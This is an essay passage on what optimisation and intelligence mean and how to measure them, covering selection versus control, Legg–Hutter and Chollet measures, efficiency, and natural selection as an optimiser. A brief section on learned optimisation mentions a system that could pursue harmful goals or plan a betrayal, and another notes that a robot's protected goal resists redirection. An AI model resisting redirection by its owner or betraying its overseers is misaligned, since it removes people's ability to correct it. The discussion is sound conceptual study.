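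Filan later reversed the case in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A fairly good Go player tries to win while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. The player's side would be more likely to win without him, so a definition that compares outcomes with and without the optimiser implies that he is optimising to lose. Filan thought Flint's definition gives the right answer here, though perhaps only when the opponent is weaker.

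One of the counterexamples from Flint's readers, proposed by Ramana Kumar, is a galaxy with a large black hole added to its middle. To the extent that matter falls in from many starting places, the galaxy becomes an optimising system whose target is a bigger black hole. Flint could accept this, since he already accepts the ball in the valley, but then we learn very little about something's power by calling it an optimising system. Unlike a robot, the galaxy would score badly on retargetability.

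A goal with no final state is a more serious problem. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster, so no set of states counts as reaching the goal. Flint had run into this problem himself when discussing the liver, where he noted that a bank balance has no upper limit. The obvious fix is to replace the target set with a ranking or a utility function and ask whether the system keeps moving up it after a disturbance. This brings back the objection about the motionless stone. A participant in the discussion answered it with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If you move the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, so the only ranking that fits treats all states as equal, and a definition can rule that ranking out.

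Two other cases are harder to repair. A programmer could add a thousand unused variables to a program and have it reset them all to zero. This makes the basin enormously larger but leaves the target the same size, so the program looks like a much stronger optimiser but is no more useful. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in a single step has no gradual progress to disturb, though it does what people ordinarily mean by optimisation.

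### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimiser" for two different kinds of thing. One is selection, in which a process can try a candidate, see how good it is, discard it and try another. Only the final choice matters. For example, a woman buying shoes can try on ten pairs, and the nine she rejects only take up her time.

A controller gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to steer during flight but can't return to the launcher to try a better route. Each turn changes which turns are possible afterwards, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change course.

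Optimisation is easier to measure in bits for selection than for control. In selection, the candidates and the scoring rule are often written down, so anyone can compare the chosen candidate with one drawn at random. A guided missile, which is an example of control, makes only one flight, so an observer has to imagine the other possible flights, assume what an unguided missile would have done, and perhaps infer the goal as well.

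Control also covers a wide range of abilities. A bottle cap has no sensors or moving parts, and the ball is little better. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated things without obviously storing a goal anywhere. The beaver is also a controller, since it builds one dam and has to live with each stick it lays. A robot may steer by a fixed formula, or simulate several routes and choose the best before it moves.

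A robot that simulates its options before acting uses selection inside a controller. So does a chess program, which examines many moves before playing one, and so does a person deliberating. We need to assess both how good such a system's choice is according to its own model of the world and how well the choice turns out. A robot with an excellent planner and a wrong map will do well on the first assessment and badly on the second, because the best route on its map will lead it into a wall.

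Selection and control can nest in other ways. Engineers often use selection to produce a controller, for instance by training a robot's neural network in a physics simulation. A good search program also needs some control, because testing each candidate takes computing time and the program has to choose which one to test next.

Demski tried several ways of making the boundary between selection and control exact, and none satisfied him. He thought the best was that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. By this definition, a gambler facing a row of slot machines is a controller, even though the machines never change, because he pays for each pull he makes to find out which is best. Natural selection is a standard example of selection, but it doesn't fit the definition because the organisms being tried out actually exist. Demski eventually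 suspected that "selection" and "control" may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, restricts the term "optimiser" to systems that search internally for options that score well on an objective they represent. This definition excludes the bottle cap, but also plants. Demski worried that a controller might pursue a harmful result very effectively without any internal search. Such a system would be unlikely to plan a betrayal but could still do damage, so whether a system searches internally is a poor measure of its power.

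### Generality and accumulation

The beaver repairs its dam, adapts to different streams, and builds something that chance would not produce. Yet beavers have had little effect on the world compared with humans or natural selection. In the essay that uses the cat to separate the object level from the meta level, Yudkowsky argues that this is because animal brains before humans lacked both generality and accumulation.

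Generality is the range of problems on which a process can optimise. Natural selection gave beavers the ability to build dams and bees the ability to build hives, but neither animal invented its own speciality or can work out the other's. Accumulation means keeping earlier gains so that later steps can build on them. A cat learns a good deal about its neighbourhood, but most of that is lost when it dies. Yudkowsky therefore called animal brains "pieces but not players" in the history of optimisation.

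A reader objected that calling animal brains "not players" overlooks mating. Many animals inspect possible mates and reject some of them, so their brains help to decide which genes spread. The objection is fair, but most of the claim still holds, because the gains from mate choice accumulate in genes, and natural selection would preserve them there regardless of what the animals remembered.

One reviewer found generality missing from Flint's account. The reviewer argues that an agent can steer many possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in, so it has to learn. Considering only optimising systems and ignoring learning puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI, though they call for quite different remedies.

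Robustness and generality can look alike. One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own factory, which would stay on the bottle whatever anyone did to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances, and the reader proposed this as the difference between an optimiser and a mere object. Another reader asked how to count the circumstances, since a boulder would outperform a person at many tasks, such as staying where it is, in most situations that are likely to arise. A measure of generality therefore needs a list of problems and a weight for each.

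### Weighting every possible problem

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a list that contains every environment a computer could simulate. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, sets out their formula as

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
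- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward that could come next.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected reward in that environment, $\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_i w_i r_i\right)$. Each reward $r_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and say how much the reward at each moment counts.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer.
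- $V^{\pi}$ is the agent's intelligence, which also lies between 0 and 1.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. Noughts and crosses has a shorter program than chess, so it counts for more. A beaver would do well in environments that reward building dams and badly in most others, so its total score would be low. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find $K$, the length of the shortest program, for every environment.

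If all problems counted equally, instead of simple environments counting for more, no optimiser would score higher than any other. The no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) shows that every optimisation algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

Suppose there are three boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. That makes eight possible arrangements. The first box you open, whichever it is, contains a prize in four of the eight. Whatever you find there, the next box you open contains a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. So after opening a given number of boxes, you will have found the same number of prizes on average whether you went from left to right or followed an elaborate rule based on what you had found. The theorem assumes that you never open the same box twice.

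Hibbard proved a similar result for agents. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. For every environment in which a certain action in a certain state earns a reward of 1, there is another that is identical except that the action earns 0. The agent has the same experiences in both until it reaches that state, so it can't tell them apart. This holds for every state and action, so all agents get the same average reward and count as equally intelligent, even one that acts at random.

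General intelligence is possible despite the no-free-lunch theorem, because the world people live in is not a random choice from all possible worlds. It has regularities, so an agent that learns from the past will do better than one that doesn't. Legg and Hutter's formula can rank agents because it favours regular worlds, giving more weight to environments that short programs can describe.

But which environments have short programs depends on the computer. Legg and Hutter observed that changing the computer alters $K$ by no more than a fixed amount that is the same for every environment, though they warned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard showed how large the effect can be by describing a computer on which the program "1" runs one chosen environment, while the program for any other environment must start with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a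 weight of one half, and adding more zeros makes the combined weight of all the others as small as one likes.

Suppose the chosen environment is a simulated stream that rewards building dams from sticks, and every other program needs 20 zeros. An agent's intelligence is then half its score at building dams, plus less than a millionth for everything else it can do, so a beaver would rank above most professors. Even AIXI, the ideal agent defined to rank first, can lose to another agent if the ranking uses a different computer.

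Hibbard had other doubts about the weights. Favouring short programs makes sense when the programs are explanations, since simpler explanations are better, but here the programs are environments that test the agent, and longer ones tend to be harder. If early rewards count most, a lucky first move in a simple environment may add more to the score than real skill in a difficult one. An agent also needs time to learn a complicated environment, and by then the rewards may hardly count.

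His remedy was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, representing actions and observations as numbers and setting upper and lower limits on program length. These worlds would resemble the physical one, where similar actions usually have similar results. He acknowledged that the usefulness of any such measure depends on how well its weights reflect our world. Generality then means doing well at problems that people expect to matter. This definition is less universal than Legg and Hutter's formula but closer to what most people want to know.

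### Efficiency

A process could meet all these criteria and still be too slow to be useful. In late 2008 Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means general and "efficient" refers to the bits of optimisation divided by the resources used.

Efficiency alone is no use as a measure of an optimiser's power. If the ball comes to rest in the lowest tenth of the valley, it scores about 3.3 bits without using any fuel or computing time, so dividing its score by the resources it used would make it infinitely efficient. The robot needs a battery and a processor to get the ball to the same place, but it can do so even when there is a fence in the way.

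Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense. He proposed what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output at a task for every combination of inputs. A bakery's output, for example, depends on its ovens, flour and bakers. If it has one oven and ten bakers, an eleventh baker adds hardly any bread, while a second oven might add a lot. Dividing bread by bakers would not show this. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group a mind's many tasks and inputs into a few kinds, and to decide which inputs count as its intelligence.

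One chess program may play better than another when each has a second per move, but worse when each has an hour. A single ratio of skill to time can't describe either program, so each needs a curve showing its skill at different time limits.

Yudkowsky conceded in his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), that dividing bits of optimisation by computing steps was "a very naive method". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because 40 extra bits mean it hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing.

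He then asked whether Hanson's method was any less naive, since a rate of change also divides output by input. That isn't a strong reply, because a rate of change can differ from one level of input to the next, which is what the bakery needs. His other objections are better. Division works for things that come in interchangeable units, like flour, but the products of thought mostly don't. A second copy of a file is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first, and it's hard to say how many resources went into an essay that draws on a thousand memories.

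Economists could use market prices to measure everything in the same unit, but somebody has to set the prices. Yudkowsky remarked that a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Prices also can't be used to measure the intelligence of the whole economy, since the economy produced them. The same problem arises inside a machine: if it would trade two units of processing power for one of memory, memory may be that valuable, or the machine may be bad at using its processor.

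Yudkowsky fell back on a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He thought humans clearly outranked natural selection by this standard, because human engineers given 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would produce things far superior to anything in biology. No one can run that comparison, but few people would doubt his prediction. The ordering is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked, including the two chess programs. Most of Hanson's point about division therefore stands, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had a list of inputs that would work for a mind of unknown design.

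Efficiency also depends on features of the problem that bits don't measure. A reader asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require printing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task needs a composer, while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first would be harder for someone trying strings at random with a tester that returns only "right" or "wrong". Another reader replied that it becomes easy again if the tester scores how close each attempt was. How hard a target is to hit therefore depends on the feedback available as well as on the target's size.

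### Learning as the thing to measure

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, shifted attention from performance to learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

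$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet's reason was that a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in more knowledge or supplying more practice. Deep Blue played chess extremely well because its programmers had built in a great deal of chess knowledge, and it couldn't have learned draughts. A child who learns to play reasonable chess over a weekend is much less skilled than Deep Blue but scores higher on this measure. The beaver scores poorly because so much of its skill is inborn.

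Chollet's measure of efficiency differs from the one Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed. It divides by information and ignores computing time, so a learner that needs three examples and a month of calculation can score higher than one that needs thirty examples and a second. Chollet acknowledged that time or energy could also be counted, but chose to concentrate on information. He also had to specify a range of tasks in advance, and recommended the range that humans can handle. This restriction deals with the no-free-lunch theorem because the measure no longer claims to cover all possible problems.

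Chollet's formula relies on program lengths, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He offered a set of visual puzzles called ARC as a practical approximation. Each puzzle comes with only a few worked examples, and solving it is meant to require only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

Chollet's measure is an incomplete guide to power because a system can learn inefficiently and still become very capable. A robot that needed a million hours of simulated practice to learn to pick any lock would be a very inefficient learner, but it could still break into locked houses. The measure is more useful for predicting how the robot would cope with a kind of door that was not in the simulation.

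### What can be measured, and what conflicts

Robustness is the easiest criterion to test. An experimenter can list some disturbances, apply each one and record whether the system recovers, though the result holds only for that list. Retargetability is also easy to test when engineers can find where the goal is stored, as they can in a simple robot but not in a beaver. Efficiency can be measured on a single task with a single interchangeable resource. For example, plotting a chess program's results against its thinking time gives a small piece of Hanson's production function. Generality can only be measured as an average over tasks that somebody has chosen. Yudkowsky offered no unit for accumulation, and measuring it would require comparing what successive generations can make.

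Some of the criteria also conflict. Yudkowsky wanted a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts, but he admitted that this conflicts with having a practical test. It's illegal to pocket your opponent's queen in a chess tournament, but in ordinary life a move outside the expected rules may be the cleverest one. A tester has to fix the rules to say in advance what would count as success, and doing so excludes such moves. Yudkowsky saw a similar conflict between practical testing and comparing systems that have different goals, because a test usually rewards progress towards only one goal.

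Robustness can work against retargetability. If the robot's designers protect its stored goal from faults and tampering, the robot will be harder to disrupt but also harder for its owner to redirect.

Generality and efficiency conflict in theory, since the no-free-lunch theorem implies that an optimiser that does better on some problems must do worse on others. A beaver, for example, builds dams efficiently because it is specialised for them, and it cannot build hives. But an optimiser may do worse mostly on problems with no regularity, which it might never meet, so a process that is both more general and more efficient than a beaver is quite possible.

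## Natural selection as an optimiser

Natural selection produced both the beaver and the bee, so it can solve a much wider range of problems than either animal can. It works wherever individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose birds catch fewer dark moths than pale ones on sooty tree trunks, and dark moths have dark young. The next generation will contain more dark moths, though neither the moths nor the birds intended it.

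In natural selection as a search procedure, the population is the set of candidates. Mutation produces new candidates, as does the mixing of two parents' genes in sexual species. Survival and breeding serve as the evaluation, and inheritance carries the results forward. There is no separate record of failures, so a mutation that killed its bearer a thousand generations ago can recur and kill another organism.

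### Keeping partial successes

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins showed how much inheritance adds to a search, using a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which could be one of 26 letters or a space, so there are $27^{28}$ possible strings, or about $1.2 \times 10^{40}$. Hitting the line in a single random draw is therefore worth about 133 bits. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had produced one random string, the odds that at least one matched the line would be about even on the higher figure and one in twelve billion on the lower.

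John Wentworth's *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021), an essay about finding good colleagues, describes how many candidates one-shot selection requires. An employer who wants someone from the better half of the population at maths has to test about two people. If she also wants the better half at writing, and the two skills are unrelated, she has to test about four. Each further requirement like these adds one bit of selection and doubles the number, so $k$ bits need about $2^k$ candidates, and testing everyone alive gives only about 33 bits. Training someone in both skills, by contrast, takes roughly the sum of the times needed to teach each.

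Cumulative selection has the same advantage as training. Dawkins's program started with a random string, made many copies with occasional typing errors, kept the copy closest to the target and repeated the process with that copy. His first run reached the target in 43 generations. A simpler search, which changes one position at a time and keeps each letter once it is right, illustrates why this works. No position needs more than 27 tries, so the 28-character target needs at most $27 \times 28 = 756$. An extra letter adds at most 27 tries to this search, but it multiplies the expected number of blind draws by 27.

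Dawkins knew that his weasel program was unrealistic because it had a target in advance. That matters less than it seems, since predators and hunger can select among moths without anybody knowing what the best moth would look like. A more serious difference is that the program rewarded every correct letter, while half an enzyme may be useless. How often partial successes improve survival or reproduction largely determines how fast selection can work and whether it can reach a good design at all.

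### How many bits a generation

If each couple has sixteen children and two of them survive to breed, survival selects one child in eight, which is 3 bits. The geneticist Motoo Kimura used similar reasoning in 1961 to argue that a population gains at most one bit per generation if it doubles by breeding and then halves by death. Worden (2022) defends a similar limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, which he first derived in 1995. With $N$ offspring per couple, he puts the long-term gain below about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation. He counts only information that shows up in bodies or behaviour. For example, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if blue eyes take over completely. The limit applies to all traits under selection combined, so he expects the brain's share to be well under a bit per generation.

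The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome is a row of $G$ bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if new variants come only from mutation, but on the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits if parents also mix their genes.

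Random genomes of 10,000 bits have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the better half of the population averages about 5,040. If genomes are only copied, selection soon uses up these differences and has to wait for new mutations. When two good mutations appear in different families, the families compete and one of the mutations is usually lost. Sex can put both into the same child. Sex also keeps the population varied, so the next generation again includes some children well above average for selection to favour.

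MacKay counts bits differently from Yudkowsky's formula. The first generation gains 40 bits by MacKay's count but only about 2 by the formula, because about a fifth of random genomes have at least 5,040 good bits. But a perfect genome counts as 10,000 bits by the formula, and a large population in MacKay's model reaches that point within a few hundred generations. The average gain is therefore tens of bits per generation by either count.

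Worden objected that MacKay never properly defined the information, and that the effects of real genes don't add up in this way. A protein works only if its whole chain folds correctly, and one missing enzyme can stop a series of reactions however good the other enzymes are. He argued that fitness is at least a product of different genes' contributions. That alone doesn't refute MacKay, because his model uses only the ranking of individuals. If each good bit multiplied fitness by 1.01 instead of adding 1, the same individuals would survive. The objection does hold when one factor can be zero, or when a change that helps in one genome does harm in another.

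Worden also considered a new trait that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. He divided its evolution into ten stages of 4 bits. At each stage, one individual in sixteen has the right combination by chance, and with a 2 per cent advantage this type takes about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could think of no way for sex to speed up the spread. But the stages must happen in sequence only if each depends on the one before. Otherwise all ten can spread at once, and recombination can bring them together in the same animals in roughly a tenth of the time.

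Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't require additive fitness. They measure information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations one would expect with selection and those one would expect by chance. The gain per generation is at most $kN\langle C\rangle$, where $N$ is the population size, $k$ is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents, and $\langle C\rangle$ is the expected cost of selection. For a given population,

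$$C = \sum_g x_g\, \hat{w}_g \log_2 \hat{w}_g$$

where $x_g$ is the share of the population with genotype $g$ and $\hat{w}_g$ is that genotype's fitness divided by the average. If half the population has all the children, $\hat{w}$ is 2 for that half and $C$ is 1 bit. Kimura would then allow a gain of one bit, whereas an asexual population of 100 has a ceiling of 100 bits.

Populations come near this ceiling only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a breeder lets just one of 100 animals reproduce, so that its gene takes over at once. The cost of selection is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits. The population gains only that much information, although the ceiling was over 600 bits. Most of the selection just made the gene spread faster, which doesn't affect where the population ends up. Hledík and colleagues think that Kimura and Worden found such strict limits because they left chance out of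 their models, which amounts to assuming selection this strong. They calculate that a sexual population of 10,000 could in theory gain 600 million bits in a million generations, about a tenth of what the human genome could hold, though they doubt that this happened.

Selection also has to maintain information that mutation keeps destroying. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits, even though each gene contributed less than a tenth of a bit. Yudkowsky had already seen the same effect. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he argued for a tight limit on how much information a genome can keep, then added a note that his own simulation of a sexual population didn't match it. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information kept rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík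 and colleagues' formula gives the same relationship when selection is weak and mutations are frequent.

### Bacteria in a constant environment

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the staff freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants. The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the staff froze them during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *The stagnation paradox* (2021), and the experiment has since resumed.

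Lenski's group defines fitness as the ratio of two bacterial strains' growth rates when they share a flask. Two curves fit the first 50,000 generations well. One is a hyperbola, $w = 1 + 0.7007\,t/(t+4431)$, which levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law, $w = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.095}$, which gets flatter but has no upper limit. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested both curves with more than 1,100 new competitions, using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by an average of 5.1 per cent. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola only 1.3. The bacteria were still improving after tens of thousands of generations in the same conditions, though 60,000 generations can't prove that they would improve for ever.

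Lenski's *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) gives two reasons for the slowing. Families with different good mutations compete with each other, as in MacKay's asexual model, and a given mutation helps a fit bacterium less than it helps an unfit one. A model with just these two features produces a power law.

One of the twelve populations also underwent a much larger change. After about 31,500 generations, it evolved the ability to eat the citrate in its medium in the presence of oxygen, which the ancestor couldn't do. When Lenski's group restarted the population from samples frozen at different times, the ability reappeared mainly in bacteria from the later ones. Earlier mutations had evidently made the ability more likely to evolve, but they must have spread for some other reason, since they didn't yet let the bacteria eat citrate. The other eleven populations had not evolved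 the ability by 60,000 generations.

A fitness gain in this experiment doesn't mean that an evolved strain would do better than its ancestor if each grew alone. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer, larger cells when they grow alone. The ranking of strains can also depend on the formula used to calculate fitness. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare fitness per daily cycle, which subtracts one strain's growth from the other's, with fitness per generation, which divides them. Suppose mutant A doubles six times while its competitor doubles five times, and mutant B, in a separate flask, doubles four times while the same competitor doubles 3.2 times. A is fitter per cycle, with a difference of 1 against 0.8, but B is fitter per generation, with a ratio of 1.25 against 1.2.

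### Does selection maximise anything?

The usual answer is fitness, and in the simplest case there is a proof. Let each type breed true in an infinite population without mutation, and let each type have a fixed fitness. The average fitness $\bar{w}$ then changes in one generation by

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

Average fitness cannot fall, because a variance is never negative. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* also states this as a theorem. If half the population has one child each and the other half has two, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation, two thirds of the population belong to the fitter type, so the average rises to 1.67.

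In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called a more general version the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He held that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Average fitness does not always rise, though for decades many biologists took the theorem to mean that it does. Since George Price reinterpreted the theorem in 1972, most have taken it to cover only the part of the change that selection causes directly, with the environment held constant. But selection also changes the environment, because it includes the other members of the population.

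Natural selection can make every tree in a forest worse off. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees produces ten seeds, and a single tall tree that gets more light produces twelve. In a forest of tall trees, where all have spent energy on trunks, each produces seven, and a lone short tree in the shade produces four. Tall trees always produce more seeds than their short neighbours, so they take over, and the average falls from ten seeds per tree to seven.

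The way genes are inherited can also prevent a whole population from being of the fittest type. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while those with two copies develop a serious disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy are the fittest, but on average only half the children of two such parents also have one copy, so a population made up entirely of the fittest type would not stay that way.

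In other cases there is no fittest type, because the variants displace one another in a cycle. Some *E. coli* strains make a poison that kills sensitive strains. A resistant strain that doesn't make the poison outgrows the poisoners, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth. Such cycles don't always arise. Lenski and a colleague ran hundreds of competitions between 21 samples from one of the long-term populations and found no significant departure from a consistent ranking.

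Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist, argued that organisms rather than populations maximise fitness. His "Formal Darwinism" project tried to prove links between changes in gene frequencies and an optimisation problem for the individual organism. One such link is that if every organism makes the best choice open to it, no gene is spreading through selection and no available alternative could spread. If these links hold, biologists who ask what a beaver's dam is for can treat the beaver as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, which includes its effects on relatives.

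The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha thought these links were weaker than they looked. Birch pointed out that the links describe what holds if organisms are already at an optimum, and don't show that selection will take them there. In the sickle-cell case, for example, the population settles with many people far from the best genotype. Okasha accepted that treating an organism as an agent can be useful, but only when its parts work towards a common end, which they don't do when some genes spread at the expense of the rest of the body. Grafen replied that he was justifying a way of studying adaptations and had not claimed that selection always reaches the best design.

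Birch's objection is right about the dynamics, but natural selection can still be an optimisation process without maximising average fitness. It needs an ordering that helps people predict what will happen. Fitness provides one in Lenski's flasks, where the ranking is consistent and later bacteria beat earlier ones, but not for the three strains that displace each other in a cycle.

### Peaks that populations may never reach

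Biologists often picture evolution as a climb over a fitness landscape. Each point is a genotype, its neighbours differ from it in one gene, and its height is its fitness. If each gene helps or harms regardless of the others, as in Dawkins's program, there is one peak and every improvement leads towards it. But a mutation that helps alongside one set of genes may do harm alongside another, which biologists call sign epistasis. A population can then get stuck on a low peak because any one mutation lowers fitness, even though two together would raise it.

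Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, studied a different difficulty. A population may keep improving and still not reach even a local peak in any feasible time. Suppose there are three genes, each with versions 0 and 1, and fitness rises along the sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The only peak, 100, is one mutation away from 000, but a population that takes the small improvements can pass through all eight genotypes to get there. With thirty genes, such a sequence has over a billion steps.

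In this small example a population may well find a shortcut. Kaznatcheev's earlier paper, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), describes single-peaked landscapes where populations usually fail to find one. Every starting point has an upward path to the peak with fewer steps than there are genes, but the expected number of steps a population takes grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. The paper also considers the NK model, a standard landscape model in which $K$ other genes affect each gene's contribution. For $K$ of 2 or more, finding a local peak is as hard as any problem in a class called PLS, which covers searches for a solution that no small change improves. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. If so, no evolutionary process, known or unknown, could quickly reach a local peak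 on every such landscape.

These results concern the worst case. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) shows that if the genes linked by sign epistasis form a tree, with no loops, any series of improvements reaches a local peak in few steps. Nobody knows how common hard landscapes are in nature, and the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) leaves their relevance to future work. Lenski's bacteria keep improving without levelling off, which would be expected on a hard landscape but also follows from the simple model of competing families and diminishing returns.

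The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked instead which kinds of behaviour can evolve in a reasonable time. In his 2009 model, an ideal function $f$ gives the best response, $+1$ or $-1$, to every situation $x$. An organism carries its own function $r$, whose performance is the average agreement

$$\mathrm{Perf}(r) = \sum_x D(x)\, f(x)\, r(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability of meeting situation $x$. Selection acts on this average alone, so it receives no information about which responses were wrong. A class of functions counts as evolvable if, for any ideal function in the class, a population of moderate size comes close to it within a moderate number of generations. "Moderate" here means no more than some fixed power of the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

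Suppose a cell does best to make an enzyme only when certain chemicals are all present. If every combination of chemicals is equally likely, such rules are evolvable, because a rule that gets part of the list right does better than one that doesn't. Now suppose the cell should make the enzyme only when an odd number of the listed chemicals is present. An odd-number rule with even one chemical missing from its list is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, so there are no partial successes to build on. In Valiant's model, odd-number rules are not evolvable.

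### If evolution could do it, can engineers?

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or a theory of how minds work. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s onwards that engineers should therefore be able to build intelligent machines, just as birds had shown that heavy things can fly long before anybody built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of this argument.

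One version of the argument from evolution is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to design if a blind process produced it. This also needs a premise about how clever engineers are compared with evolution, which we can't get from the history of life. The other version is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate $10^{25}$ neurons, a deliberately high figure for all the animals alive at one time, over a billion years of evolution. To finish within a year, a computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, though the neuron models they list imply a lower end nearer $10^{34}$. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence and leaving out things like the contest between immune systems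 and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce it by a factor of $10^5$ or $10^{25}$.

Both versions assume that the evolution of intelligence on Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, anyone wondering about the question would live on a planet where it had, so human existence seems to be no evidence of how hard it was. This is an observation selection effect, like judging the odds of a lottery by asking only winners.

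How much the effect matters depends on how people should reason about their own existence. The Self-Indication Assumption says we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be vastly more creatures like us, so this rule makes it almost impossible to believe that we evolved through extreme luck. That saves the argument, but the rule has a serious drawback. Anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

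The alternative is the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which one should reason as if one were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Observers on any planet would then find that intelligence had evolved there, however unlikely that was, but they wouldn't necessarily find that similar abilities had also evolved in species that are not their ancestors. On Earth, such abilities did evolve in other species. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants are also intelligent, and their lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, respectively. Getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain therefore probably didn't require extreme luck. However, the worm-like ancestor may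 have been a lucky start, and crows may have a kind of brain that could never develop into one like ours.

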